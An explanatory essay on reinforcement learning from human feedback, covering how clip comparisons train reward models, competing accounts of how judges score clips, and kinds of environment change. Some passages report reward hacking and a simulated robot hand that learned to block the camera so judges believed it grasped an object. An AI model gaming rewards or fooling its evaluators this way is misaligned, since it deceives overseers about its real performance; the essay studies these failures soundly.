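# Training agents on human judgements of progress, and what that training leaves open when the environment changes

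## How comparisons of short clips train an agent

Reinforcement learning from human feedback is a family of methods for teaching a computer program, the agent, from people's judgements of its behaviour. In the most common form, people compare two examples of its behaviour and say which is better. An algorithm turns many such answers into a numerical score, and the agent practises until its behaviour scores highly. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind showed in 2017 that this works for simulated robots and Atari video games, with judges who watched clips only a second or two long. Developers of large language models have since adopted related methods. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) credits human feedback with a decisive role in directing those models toward human objectives.

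Judges assess behaviour in one environment, and their answers are based partly on how they believe that environment works. If the environment later changes in a way nobody foresaw, the training may not have settled what the agent should do or what it will do. Both depend on how the training uses the judges' answers.

### Agents, environments and rewards

Suppose a household wants a robot to clear the kitchen table. The robot is the agent. The environment is everything the robot acts on, including the rules that determine how its actions change things. A state is a complete description of the environment at one moment, including the position of every glass. The robot receives only an observation, which is less complete because its camera cannot see behind the teapot. At each step the robot takes an action, such as closing its gripper by a centimetre, and the environment moves to a new state.

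Transition dynamics are the probabilities that an action taken in one state will lead to each possible next state. A quick grip might lift a dry glass 99 times out of 100, but a wet glass only 80 times. The policy is the rule by which the robot chooses its actions, usually a neural network. A reward function gives each step a number, such as 1 when a plate reaches the sink or minus 10 when a glass breaks. Reinforcement learning adjusts the policy by trial and error to raise the total reward.

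OpenAI's *Part 1*, a chapter of the company's online introduction to the field, gives the probability that a policy π produces a particular run τ of T steps as

$$P(\tau\mid\pi)=\rho_0(s_0)\prod_{t=0}^{T-1}P(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t)\,\pi(a_t\mid s_t)$$

Here ρ₀ is the probability of the starting state, P is the transition dynamics, and π(a | s) is the probability that the policy chooses action a in state s. Training tries to raise the average total reward over all possible runs, with each run weighted by its probability. The best policy therefore depends on both the reward function and the transition dynamics. If the glasses are wet one morning, the rewards stay the same, but the quick grip that used to earn the most may now earn less than a slow one.

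Reinforcement learning needs a reward function, and nobody knows how to write one for most household tasks. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the examples of cleaning a table and scrambling an egg. Such rewards are hard to write because they must be calculated from what the robot's sensors register. If a robot loses a point for every plate in its camera's view, it can avoid the penalty by turning the camera to the wall. Researchers call this reward hacking, in which an agent gets a high reward through a loophole without doing the task.

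A backflip is easier to recognise than to define in a formula. Almost anyone can watch a simulated robot for two seconds and say whether it is doing one. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), the post that announced the work, describes a backflip formula that the researchers spent two hours writing. The formula multiplies the speed of backward rotation by the sum of one, 0.3 times the robot's height, 0.1 times a measure of how hard the motors drive the joints, and 0.05 times the speed of backward sliding. It has no term for completing the turn or for landing upright. A robot trained on it did flip, but the researchers thought the result was much less elegant than the one human feedback produced.

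People can also convey a goal without a formula by demonstrating it. An algorithm can copy a person's movements or infer from them what reward the person was pursuing. This helps little with a one-legged simulated robot, because no person can control its joints well enough to demonstrate a convincing backflip. But a person can still judge which of two attempts is better.

### From two clips to a reward function

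The 2017 method trains two neural networks at the same time, a policy and a reward model. The algorithm learns the reward model from human judgements and uses it as the reward function, in place of the formula that nobody could write.

At first the agent moves at random. The program records short clips of this behaviour and shows a person two at a time. Clips lasted 1.5 seconds in the robot tasks and 25 steps, or about 1.7 seconds, in the Atari games. The person answers that the left clip is better, that the right one is better, that they tie, or "can't tell". The program drops the pair if the answer is "can't tell" and otherwise stores both clips with the answer. A tie counts as half a preference for each clip.

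Most of the judges were contractors who knew nothing about the algorithm and had a short instruction for each task. They were told to judge Hopper, a one-legged robot, first by whether its centre moved to the right and then, if the clips were tied, by its height. In Pong, good play meant hitting the ball past the opponent's paddle and not missing it. The contractors played each Atari game for five minutes before judging it. They then took 3 to 5 seconds to answer on average.

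The two clips that a judge compares usually begin in different states, so one may show a robot in mid-stride and the other a robot that has already fallen on its back. Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that this complicates the interpretation of the judge's answers, but they use the comparisons anyway because their results were good.

The researchers asked people to compare clips rather than score them because people found it much easier to compare consistently. To test how this choice affected learning, they also trained a reward model directly on the true total reward of each clip. Learning from comparisons worked much better on the robot tasks, probably because the size of the rewards varies so much from clip to clip. On Atari, neither method had a consistent edge. Using single frames instead of clips in the robot tasks would have required significantly more comparisons for the same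 result. Longer clips gave more information per clip but less per frame. Judges needed a moment to understand even a short clip, so the researchers chose roughly the shortest length at which judging time grew in proportion to clip length.

The next step is to fit the reward model. It takes a single step of behaviour, an observation o and an action a, and returns a number r̂(o, a). (For Atari it takes the last four frames instead.) The sum of these numbers over a clip is the clip's partial return. If R̂₁ and R̂₂ are the partial returns of the clips σ¹ and σ², the predicted probability that the judge prefers the first clip is

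$$\hat P[\sigma^1\succ\sigma^2]=\frac{\exp(\hat R_1)}{\exp(\hat R_1)+\exp(\hat R_2)},\qquad \hat R_i=\sum_t \hat r(o^i_t,a^i_t)$$

This is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It is related to the Elo rating system in chess, in which the gap between two players' ratings gives the chance that one beats the other.

If the rewards in two clips add up to 3 and 1, the formula gives e³ / (e³ + e¹), or about 0.88, so the model predicts that the judge will choose the first clip about 88 times in 100. Sums of 103 and 101 would give the same answer, since only the difference matters. The zero point of the learned reward is therefore arbitrary, and the algorithm rescales the reward model's output to an average of zero and a fixed spread before the agent trains on it. Using a plain sum also assumes that the judge does not care when in the clip a good thing happens.

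The algorithm adjusts the reward model so that its predictions fit the recorded answers as closely as possible. The measure of misfit is the cross-entropy loss, summed over the database D of comparisons:

$$\text{loss}(\hat r)=-\sum_{(\sigma^1,\sigma^2,\mu)\in D}\mu(1)\log\hat P[\sigma^1\succ\sigma^2]+\mu(2)\log\hat P[\sigma^2\succ\sigma^1]$$

The minus sign applies to the whole sum. The pair μ records the judge's choice as (1, 0) for the first clip, (0, 1) for the second, and (½, ½) for a tie. In the example, choosing the first clip adds 0.13 to the loss. Choosing the second adds 2.13, and the algorithm then changes the network's weights in the direction that raises the predicted probability of that choice.

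People also press the wrong key, even when one clip is obviously better. The formula alone doesn't allow for this, because the predicted chance that someone picks the worse clip approaches zero as the gap between the clips grows. One slip on an easy pair could then produce a very large training loss. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed that 10% of answers are random. The prediction for the example becomes 0.9 × 0.88 + 0.1 × 0.5, or 0.84. No prediction can exceed 0.95, which limits the effect of a single mistaken answer.

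The policy meanwhile trains on the reward model's output with standard reinforcement learning algorithms, as though it were an ordinary reward. A judge compares clips of about a second and a half, but the agent maximises a total over a much longer stretch, in which later rewards count for somewhat less than earlier ones. In the Atari games, each further step of delay reduced a reward's weight by 1%, so a reward 100 steps away, the length of four clips, still carried about 37% of its full weight. The judges never have to approve the long-run plan. The reward model converts their comparisons into a reward for each step, and the policy learns whatever sequence of actions produces the highest total.

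As the policy improves, it reaches situations that no judge has seen, and the algorithm must select which of them to show. It trains three reward models instead of one, each on a different random sample of the comparisons, and uses their average (after rescaling) as the reward. It draws ten times as many candidate pairs of clips as it will show, has each model predict the judge's answer, and sends the judge the pairs on which the predictions differ most. Disagreement is only a rough sign that the existing answers are not enough to predict the new one, and in some tasks the agent learned less well with this selection than with pairs chosen at random.

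Agents trained only on early comparisons sometimes developed bizarre habits, so people keep comparing new clips throughout training, though at a falling rate. Acting, judging, fitting and practising all run in parallel, so the agent does not wait for new judgements.

Most of these ingredients existed before 2017. In *TAMER* (Knox and Stone, 2008), people sent an agent numerical rewards as they watched it act. The agent learned to predict those rewards, and in Tetris it cleared an average of more than 50 lines by its third game. *APRIL* (Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag, 2012) was meant for experts who can neither write a reward function nor demonstrate the task, as with swarms of robots. The expert ranks each new demonstration by the agent against the best previous one, and a couple of dozen rankings were enough to learn a competent policy on two small test problems. *A Bayesian Approach for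 Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Queries*, by Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli, replaced whole demonstrations with pairs of short runs and chose the pairs by disagreement between candidate policies. But both runs in a pair always started from the same state, and the "expert" was a program. Christiano and colleagues took the basic approach from Akrour's group and the style of question from Wilson's. They scaled it up with neural networks in place of hand-picked features, tasks with dozens of moving parts, and real people as judges. Because short clips are quick to judge, they collected about a hundred times as many comparisons as Akrour's group with less than ten times the human hours.

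### What the agents learned

For their main tests, Christiano and colleagues took tasks that already had a reward function, hid it from the agents that learned from human answers, and used it to measure how well those agents did. They compared them with two other groups. One learned from a "synthetic" judge, a program that always picks the clip with the higher true reward. The other trained on the true reward directly.

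The researchers also removed other sources of information about the goal. In the standard versions of the robot tasks, an episode ends when the robot falls over, which gives the agent some information about falling. They replaced these endings with a penalty that the agent had to learn about from feedback. They blacked out the score on the Atari screen. They also removed the usual penalty for large motor forces from the robots' true reward, because a judge cannot see those forces in a clip.

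With 700 comparisons, the agents nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning on all eight simulated robotics tasks, although they learned less steadily. With 1,400 synthetic answers, they did slightly better than agents trained on the true reward. Christiano and colleagues suspect that the reward model had learned to reward behaviour that usually comes just before a high reward, which makes learning easier. Human answers ranged from half as efficient as synthetic ones to equally efficient, depending on the task, except on the four-legged Ant, where they clearly worked better. The contractors had been told to prefer clips in which the robot stood upright, and this turned out to help it learn to walk.

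Small differences between the human and synthetic results deserve little weight. The synthetic results are averages over five runs, while each human result comes from a single run, and on two of the eight tasks the judge was one of the researchers. The broad finding is better supported, since it holds across tasks as different as balancing a pole and making a four-legged robot walk.

Results were more mixed on the seven Atari games, each with 5,500 human comparisons. With 3,300 synthetic answers, the agents matched or came close to ordinary reinforcement learning on BeamRider and Pong. On Seaquest and Qbert they approached that level more slowly, and on Space Invaders and Breakout they improved a good deal without reaching it. Agents trained on human answers did about as well as those trained on the same number of synthetic ones, or slightly worse, and often performed about the same as agents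 trained on 40% fewer synthetic answers. On Enduro, a driving game, agents trained on human answers did better than the standard algorithm because the judges rewarded progress toward overtaking.

Qbert was the clear failure. The player hops around a pyramid of blocks and changes their colours, and with human feedback the agent never got past the first level. Christiano and colleagues suggest that short clips of this game are confusing and hard to evaluate. Their control condition supports this explanation. An agent trained on a synthetic judge's answers about equally short clips eventually came near the level of ordinary reinforcement learning, so the learning algorithm could evidently cope with clips of that length when the answers were reliable. But there was only one human run, so it is hard to exclude other causes, such as inconsistency between contractors. *Learning through human feedback*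 (Leike, Martic and Legg, 2017), DeepMind's own account of the project, is harsher and lists Breakout beside Qbert among the games where the system "failed to work at all".

These tests only establish that human answers can replace a reward function that someone has already written. The method is meant for cases in which nobody has. The researchers therefore taught three behaviours for which no reward function existed, and judged the clips themselves:

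- Hopper learned to do backflips one after another, landing upright each time, from about 900 comparisons. The judging took less than an hour, during which the simulated robot accumulated about 70 hours of experience.
- Half-Cheetah, a two-legged running robot, learned to move forward on one leg from 800 comparisons, also in under an hour.
- The Enduro agent learned to drive level with other cars instead of overtaking them, from about 1,300 comparisons. It managed this for a substantial fraction of each episode, but changes in the background confused it.

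None of the three has a score. The evidence is video, and the people who judged the backflip a success had also trained the agent to do it. That seems acceptable for a backflip, since anyone can watch the video and check.

Published figures differ on how much of the agent's behaviour the judges saw. In the arXiv version of their paper, the source of the results above, Christiano and colleagues put the share at less than 1% of the agent's interactions with the environment. In the abstract on the NeurIPS website, they give about 0.1%, and Leike and colleagues repeat that figure. The larger figure fits the experimental details better. For an Atari game, 5,500 pairs of 25-step clips contain 275,000 steps, or 0.55% of the 50 million steps of training. For the backflip, 900 pairs of 1.5-second clips last 45 minutes out of 70 hours, or about 1%.

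On either figure, the reward model supplied the reward for at least 98% of what the agent did, in situations that resembled the judged clips to varying degrees. This made the method affordable. Christiano and colleagues estimated that an Atari run cost about $25 in computing and that 5,000 human answers cost about $36 at the US minimum wage. Because the two costs were already close, they saw little to gain from reducing human time further.

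### When the judge cannot see what happened

OpenAI's researchers acknowledged that the algorithm's performance is "only as good as the human evaluator's intuition" about which behaviour looks correct. An evaluator with a poor grasp of the task gives poor guidance. An agent can also learn behaviour that earns good judgements by misleading the evaluator.

In one example, a simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp an object while the judge watched through a single fixed camera. The hand learned to place itself between the camera and the object, so that it appeared to be holding something it was not touching. The algorithm had worked as designed. The judge preferred clips that looked like a grasp, the reward model learned to predict those preferences, and the policy found a way to satisfy the reward model without grasping the object. A real grasp and a fake one looked the same from that angle,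 so the judge's comparisons could not distinguish them.

OpenAI fixed this case by adding thick white lines to the scene so that the judges could estimate depth. This improved the judges' view without changing the learning algorithm. The fix also depended on somebody noticing the trick, which is easy enough with a simulated hand and a ball but harder when the work is long or technical. The post describes a single incident and gives no rate, so it shows that the failure is possible but provides little evidence of how common it is. The hand fooled the judges in the same scene in which it trained, so the failure did not depend on a change in the environment.

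*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) later developed a theory of the problem. It proved that when judges see only part of the scene and the algorithm treats their answers as if they had seen all of it, training can favour policies that appear to perform better than they do, that sacrifice real performance to make a good impression, or that do both.

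## What a judge means by progress toward a goal

A judge who can see everything in a clip still has to guess what would happen next. In the table-clearing task, a clip might end with the robot halfway to the sink, holding a plate. If the reward is 1 for each plate that reaches the sink, this clip scores 0. Most people would still choose it over a clip in which the robot stands idle, because they expect the plate to get there, but the robot may be about to drop it.

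The 2017 algorithm predicts each choice between two clips only from the rewards inside them. If judges choose a clip partly because of what they expect to happen next, the reward model can fit their answers only by assigning reward to the promising step itself.

### Three ways to score a clip

Researchers have proposed three accounts of what people compare when they compare clips. Two of them need the idea of value. The value of a state, V\*(s), is the total reward an agent can expect from that state onward if it always acts as well as possible. Q\*(s, a) is the total it can expect if it takes action a first and acts as well as possible afterwards. The advantage of the action is the difference:

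$$A^*(s,a)=Q^*(s,a)-V^*(s)$$

The best action has an advantage of zero, and every worse action has a negative advantage. If the robot can expect a total reward of 10 and a clumsy grip cuts this to 7, the grip has an advantage of −3, even if nothing breaks until much later.

For a clip of T steps that begins in state s₀ and ends in state s_T, the three scores are

$$\text{partial return}=\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} r(s_t,a_t)$$

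$$\text{summed advantage}=\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} A^*(s_t,a_t)$$

$$\text{bootstrapped return}=\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} r(s_t,a_t)+V(s_T)$$

Most later work has kept the 2017 algorithm's partial return. Summed advantage measures how far the agent's decisions fell short of the best ones. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) proposed it in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* as regret, which is the same quantity with the sign reversed. Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, argued for bootstrapped return, which adds the judge's estimate of the reward still to come after the last state. This estimate is written V, without a star, because it may be wrong and the judge need not expect the agent to act well.

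Either of the other two scores can take the place of partial return in the Bradley-Terry formula.

The scores are close relatives. When every action has one certain outcome, the values of the states in the middle of a clip cancel out of the sum, which leaves

$$\text{summed advantage}=\text{partial return}+V^*(s_T)-V^*(s_0)$$

A judge with accurate estimates who scores by bootstrapped return therefore leaves out only the last term, the value of the starting state. If both clips start in the same state, that value is the same for both, so leaving it out doesn't change which clip the judge chooses. In the 2017 experiments, the clips usually started in different states.

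### The wall and the treasure

Knox and colleagues give the example of two clips of a car moving fast near a brick wall. In the first, the car starts out safe but ends up heading straight for the wall, about to crash badly. In the second, a crash is likely at the start, but the car ends with only a scrape. Suppose that the penalty is 5 for a scrape and 100 for a crash, that the first car can no longer avoid the wall when its clip ends, and that a scrape was the best possible outcome for the second car.

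Partial return is higher for the car that is about to crash (0, against −5 for the car that escaped) because the crash falls outside the clip. With that gap, the Bradley-Terry formula predicts that more than 99 judges in 100 would choose the car about to crash. It's hard to imagine so many choosing it. Summed advantage and bootstrapped return are both higher for the car that escaped.

In Marklund and Van Roy's example, the judge's preference depends on their beliefs about the grid. The judge wants a robot to reach a treasure quickly. In clip A, the robot takes one step left, to the edge of the grid. In clip B, it takes two steps right, toward the treasure. The judge will prefer B if they think the left edge is a dead end, but A if they think the grid wraps around, so that a robot leaving on the left reappears on the right.

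In a worked version, the robot starts in the second cell of a row of seven, and the treasure is in the seventh. The reward is −1 for each step and 10 for reaching the treasure. If the edge is a dead end, the robot needs six more steps after clip A and three more after clip B. If the row wraps, it needs only one more after clip A. The table gives the scores for both examples, with the advantages and values calculated from the judge's beliefs.

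| Clip | Partial return | Summed advantage | Bootstrapped return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car about to crash | 0 | −100 | −100 |
| Car escapes with a scrape | −5 | 0 | −5 |
| A, judge expects a dead end | −1 | −2 | 3 |
| B, judge expects a dead end | −2 | 0 | 5 |
| A, judge expects wrapping | −1 | 0 | 8 |
| B, judge expects wrapping | −2 | −3 | 5 |

Partial return ranks A higher whatever the judge believes, because A is shorter. The rankings from the other two scores reverse when the belief changes, as people's preferences presumably would.

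Summed advantage and bootstrapped return agree in both examples, but they can rank behaviour differently. Suppose a third car, on an open road, brushes a hedge through carelessness and incurs a penalty of 2. Bootstrapped return ranks it above the car that escaped the wall, with a score of −2 against −5. Summed advantage ranks it below, with −2 against 0, because the driver who escaped the wall made the best of a bad start. The measures also differ in how they score luck. Buying a lottery ticket is usually a poor decision, so it has a negative advantage even when the ticket wins, whereas partial return and bootstrapped return both count the winnings.

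### How people actually choose

The judges in Christiano and colleagues' Enduro experiment rewarded progress toward overtaking, which hints that people consider what might happen after a clip ends. If a clip ends with the agent just behind another car, the agent has earned nothing for passing that car, so the game's score cannot explain why a judge would favour the clip. A defender of partial return could reply that these judges placed some value on being close behind another car. That would fit their answers, but it would treat a means of passing cars as part of the goal.

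Marklund and Van Roy also point to the 2017 suggestion that the reward model had learned to reward behaviour that usually comes just before a high reward. This is not evidence of how people judge, because the suggestion concerned the synthetic judge, which compared only the true rewards within each clip. If the suggestion is right, a reward model can learn to reward promising steps even when the judge's comparisons take no account of what happens after the clip.

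Knox and colleagues recruited subjects through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, and showed them a delivery van on a ten-by-ten grid. Reaching the destination earned $50 and hitting a sheep cost $50, and either ended the run. Each move cost $1 on ordinary road and $2 on brick. Some cells also held a coin worth $1 or a roadblock that cost $1. Subjects learned these amounts, drove the van themselves on practice maps, and then compared 40 to 50 pairs of three-step clips. Since the researchers had set the rewards, they could calculate each clip's scores exactly and check which score best predicted the subjects' answers.

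Of 143 subjects, 58 did poorly on a test of whether they had understood the task, and another 35 at some point preferred hitting a sheep to not hitting one. The researchers dropped both groups, which left 50 people and 1,812 answers. They measured fit with the same cross-entropy loss that trains a reward model, on answers held back from the fitting:

| Account of the answers | Loss (lower is better) |
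|---|---|
| Guessing at random | 0.693 |
| Partial return | 0.620 |
| Summed advantage | 0.573 |
| Start value, partial return and end value, with fitted weights | 0.548 |

Summed advantage clearly beats partial return, but neither predicts individual answers well. Summed advantage's loss of 0.573 corresponds to assigning a probability of roughly 56% to the answer the person chose, compared with roughly 54% for partial return and 50% for guessing.

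The fitted weights are more informative than the comparison of losses, which leaves out bootstrapped return and so doesn't show whether it describes people better than summed advantage does. With the weight on partial return set to 1, the value of the end state had a weight of 0.94 and the value of the starting state had a weight of −0.53. Partial return alone would require 0 for both, summed advantage would require 1 and −1, and bootstrapped return with accurate estimates would require 1 and 0. So these subjects counted where the van ended up almost as heavily as what happened on the way, and they adjusted for its starting point about half as much as summed advantage implies. In a separate check, Knox and colleagues looked only at pairs with the same gap in partial return. The change in value over the clip still correlated with people's choices, with a rank correlation of at least 0.3.

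The result seems solid for this task, with two qualifications. The researchers deliberately picked many pairs on which partial return and summed advantage disagree, so the gap between the two would probably be smaller on clips drawn at random. The researchers also taught the subjects the rules of the grid. The experiment therefore shows that people consider expected consequences when they understand the environment, but it did not test what they do when they misunderstand it.

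### Why paying for progress can be harmless

If judges answer by advantage and the algorithm fits their answers as partial returns, the reward model learns advantages instead of rewards. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward*, a 2023 follow-up by Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, examines the consequences. The partial-return and advantage accounts both predict a choice from a sum of one number per step, so an algorithm designed to fit rewards will fit advantages equally well. The agent then trains on those advantages as though they were rewards. This mistake is mostly not serious in the environment that the judges had in mind.

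Shaped rewards give an agent credit for steps expected to lead to the goal, as well as for reaching the goal itself. Shaping speeds up learning because the agent gets guidance before it first reaches the goal. It can also teach the agent to collect rewards without doing the task. If a robot earns a point for each plate it lifts and loses nothing for putting one back, it can earn more by lifting the same plate repeatedly than by clearing the table.

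Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell described a safe form of shaping in 1999. The designer assigns every state a number Φ(s), its potential, which works like height on a hillside. Each step from state s to state s′ then earns, on top of the ordinary reward,

$$F(s,s')=\gamma\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$$

where γ is the discount factor, the weight that a reward keeps for each step of delay. With γ = 1, the robot earns a bonus for climbing and pays back the same amount for coming down. Over a whole run the bonuses add up to the potential of the last state minus the potential of the first. If every final state has a potential of zero, the total is −Φ(s₀) no matter what the robot did in between. All policies that start from the same state get the same total bonus, so the best policy stays the best. A robot that lifts a plate and puts it back ends up where it started and gains nothing.

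The learned advantage is a reward shaped in this way. If the potential of each state is its value, V\*(s), then a step earns r + V\*(s′) − V\*(s). The average of this over the possible outcomes of an action is Q\*(s, a) − V\*(s), the advantage. Knox and colleagues note that Ng's group had singled out this potential as especially desirable because it leaves the agent so little to learn.

It's also possible to see directly why the policy survives. No action has an advantage above zero, so no total can exceed zero. An agent reaches zero by taking a best action at every step, and if it ever takes a worse one, nothing later can make up the loss. In the row of seven cells with a dead end, each step toward the treasure earns 0 and each step away earns −2. The agent doesn't need to look ahead at all, because the consequences are already in the number. (Those consequences are the ones that follow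 under the old transition dynamics, which becomes important once the environment changes.)

In simulations on 100 grids, a standard learning algorithm needed less practice with the learned advantage as its reward than with the true reward. Knox and colleagues suggest this may explain why algorithms built on partial return have worked well, even though partial return describes people's judgements poorly.

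### Rewarded loops

The argument above depends on the best action in every state scoring exactly zero, but a learned advantage is only approximate. The zero point of a learned reward is also arbitrary, so adding 1.5 to the reward at every step would not change the model's predicted choices between clips of equal length.

In the row of cells, that error raises the reward for a step right from 0 to 1.5 and the reward for a step left from −2 to −0.5. A robot that steps left and then right returns to where it began and earns 1. Going straight to the treasure earns 7.5 and ends the run, while stepping back and forth forever earns an unlimited total, so the best policy for this reward never reaches the treasure. If the error added 0.5 to each step instead of 1.5, each loop would lose 1 and the robot would finish the task.

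Whether an agent that maximises undiscounted reward will finish a task therefore depends on the loop with the highest total reward. A loop is any stretch of behaviour that ends in the state where it began. The agent will avoid finishing if that total is positive, but if it is negative, the agent will finish if it can, even when it should continue indefinitely.

Knox and colleagues tested this in 1,080 runs on 90 small grids, with synthetic answers generated from summed advantage. They compared two ways of using the model's predicted advantage. In one, the agent took the action with the highest predicted advantage, which makes the zero point irrelevant. In the other, it trained on the predicted advantage as a reward. The two performed differently in 75 runs, and in 73 of these the better method was the one they had predicted from the sign of the best loop. In the other two, the difference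 was small. However, the hypothesis came from an analysis of 90 such grids, apparently the same ones, so 73 out of 75 is weaker evidence than it would be from an independent test.

Something similar seems to have happened with the human answers about the delivery van. In the first batch, both clips in a pair always contained the same number of moves before the run ended, so the answers gave no information about whether an extra move was good or bad. When a reward model that assumed partial return was fitted to this batch alone, it always led to a policy worse than moving at random. To help the partial return model, Knox and colleagues collected a second batch that included clips ending at different times. On the combined data, both partial return and summed advantage led to near-optimal driving, though summed advantage did so more often when the training set was small.

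Those extra clips suggest a partial remedy, which is to let clips continue after the task is over, at zero reward per step. The comparisons then carry some information about where zero is. In the simulations, this moved the score of the best action closer to zero in most states but did not make it exactly zero. Another remedy is to give every run the same length, so that the agent cannot gain by finishing early or late. Christiano and colleagues did this in 2017, and Knox and colleagues suspect that it became a habit partly because partial return performs so badly without it.

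### Separating goals from beliefs

A loop can spoil training even when the judge understands the environment perfectly. When the judge is mistaken about the environment, the agent can also learn the wrong goal. Suppose the row of cells ends in a wall, but the judge thinks it wraps around and so prefers the step left. An agent that knows about the wall, and assumes that the judge also knows about it and scores by advantage, can explain this preference only by inferring a large reward at the left edge, so it will go there and stay.

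Fitting a partial-return model to the answers of a judge who looks ahead is also unsafe, even when the judge's expectations are right. A chess player who cares only about winning will often choose clips in which the opponent loses a queen, and the model may then learn to reward capturing queens. Marklund and Van Roy show that the learned reward can depend on which pairs the judge sees. The model assigns more reward to an action that actually earns less if the judge often sees that action followed by a promising position.

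They learn two functions from the same comparisons, a reward r for each step and a value V for the state in which the clip ends. The judge's mistaken hopes for the left edge go into V, and the agent trains on r alone. We can tell the two apart because V depends only on where a clip ends, while r is summed over its steps. If two clips end in the same state, V cancels, so a preference between them can only come from r.

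Marklund and Van Roy prove that this works under two axioms:

- *Reward representation.* There is a reward function that captures the judge's preferences between endless futures, including gambles over such futures. Given two of them, the judge prefers the one with the higher expected total in the long run.
- *Alignment.* The judge has one picture in mind of how the future unfolds, consisting of a policy and transition dynamics. They prefer one clip to another exactly when they would prefer the endless future that starts with that clip and continues according to the picture.

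The picture can be wrong, as long as the effects of any clip eventually wear off in it, so that the long-run share of time spent in each state doesn't depend on where the clip ended.

The theorem shows that if the axioms hold, there is a pair (r, V) whose bootstrapped returns reproduce all of the judge's preferences between clips. In every such pair, r alone captures the judge's preferences between endless futures. Enough comparisons of clips therefore reveal the goal, even if the judge is wrong about how the environment works.

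The proof measures rewards against r̄, the average reward per step that the judge expects in the long run. A clip together with its imagined continuation is then worth

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\bigl(r(s_t,a_t)-\bar r\bigr)+V(s_T)$$

The judge's beliefs affect only V and r̄. Because the effects of a clip wear off, r̄ is the same number for every clip, and subtracting the same number from every step cannot change which of two endless futures is better. (In a task that the agent can end, it could, as with the rewarded loops.)

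Marklund and Van Roy also ran a simulation on a grid of five by five cells. Two simulated judges both wanted a robot to reach the top right corner. One knew that the walls were solid, and the other thought the robot could pass through them and come out on the opposite side. The judges gave different answers, but the algorithm recovered the same reward function from both. It needed about 15,000 comparisons to bring the typical error down to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, nearly three times as many as Christiano and colleagues collected for an Atari game. However, the algorithm had to learn each of the 25 cells separately, and the researchers had left out the most helpful pairs, those that end in the same state. Learning was faster when they included only such pairs.

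No people took part, so the work doesn't show that real judges satisfy the axioms, and there are reasons to doubt that they do. The subjects who judged the delivery van gave some weight to the starting state, which bootstrapped return ignores. Marklund and Van Roy suggest adding a term for it. If a judge with wrong beliefs about the environment scores purely by summed advantage, none of the three models recovers the goal, even from unlimited comparisons. Real judges may also change their minds about the environment as they watch, and then no single V describes them. The method depends on clips that show whether the judge's goals are being met. If no clip includes the treasure, the comparisons can reveal the judge's hopes of reaching it but not the reward for doing so.

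### Teaching people to judge by a chosen score

Another approach is to keep the algorithm's assumption and change how people answer. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tried this with the same kind of delivery task in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*. Without trying to change what people wanted, they tested whether subjects who had all learned the same rewards could learn to apply them in a particular way.

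In one experiment, 39 people saw each clip with its partial return, 43 saw each clip with its regret, and 42 saw only the clips. Nobody told the subjects to use the scores, but the answers of each group that saw a score fitted that score significantly better than the control group's answers did (p < 0.01 for both). The method is only a proof of concept, because calculating the scores requires the reward function that the comparisons are supposed to reveal.

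Training the judges is more practical. The researchers taught ten people to calculate partial return and ten to calculate regret, and a control group of ten learned neither. Everyone then compared 50 pairs of clips without seeing any scores. Both lessons worked, again with p < 0.01, although the test compared individual answers and each group's answers came from only ten people. Rewards learned from the regret group's answers led to near-optimal driving more often than those learned from the control group's answers. Rewards learned from the partial return group's answers led to comparatively poor results, even though that lesson had also worked.

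Changing only the question on the screen had weaker effects, which were significant for some scores in some settings. This is the easiest of the three changes to make, and any project that collects comparisons has to choose some wording anyway.

The hardest test was whether the training carries over to a new task. In practice it would have to, since people would learn the method on a task with a known reward and then judge a task without one. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues trained subjects on the delivery van task and then had them judge a spaceship flying to Earth, with different rewards. People trained on partial return kept judging by it, but the judgements of people trained on regret matched regret no better than those of untrained people. The regret group also reported more trouble concentrating and following the method. The researchers suspect that learning to calculate regret and then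 learning a new task had tired them out.

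## What counts as an unforeseen change, and the claim that training is silent about it

Suppose the table-clearing robot has finished its training. Judges have compared thousands of its clips, it works well in the family's kitchen, and nobody gives it feedback any more. If something then changes, how much the training still helps depends on what changed and on whether the change came from outside or from the robot's own learning.

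### Five changes in one kitchen

*A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kirk, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) lists four parts of an environment that can differ between training and use: the starting situations, the transition dynamics, the observations and the reward function. For a self-driving car, moving to another city changes the starting situations, a different road surface changes the transition dynamics, different weather or light changes the observations from its cameras, and a new destination changes the reward function. *NovelGym* (2024), which describes software for testing agents on such changes, lists new or altered objects separately, and all five kinds of change can happen in a kitchen.

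| What changes | In the kitchen | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Starting situation | After a party, forty glasses stand on the table instead of four | How glasses behave and what the family wants |
| Transition dynamics | The gripper's rubber pads wear smooth, so a quick grip lifts a dry glass 80 times in 100 instead of 99 | What is on the table and what the family wants |
| Kind of object | A hearing aid lies on a plate among the crumbs | How plates and glasses behave |
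| Appearance | A new lamp gives the white plates an orange tint | Every object and how it behaves |
| What people want | The family starts saving leftovers for a neighbour's hens and wants plates with food on them left on the counter | Everything in the kitchen |

The boundaries depend on what the description of a state includes. If it includes the wear on the pads, then smooth pads are an unusual starting state, and the transition dynamics, which cover every degree of wear, have not changed. Kirk and colleagues do this in their mathematics by adding a setting, called the context, to the state. The context stays fixed during each run and can affect everything except the available actions.

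The five kinds are still worth separating because they require different things of the robot. Under the new lamp, the best behaviour is unchanged, and the robot only has to recognise the plates. Smooth pads and wet glasses both make a slow grip the better way to get the same result. Once the family saves leftovers, the robot will do the wrong thing until somebody tells it about the hens, even if it recognises every object and foresees every slip.

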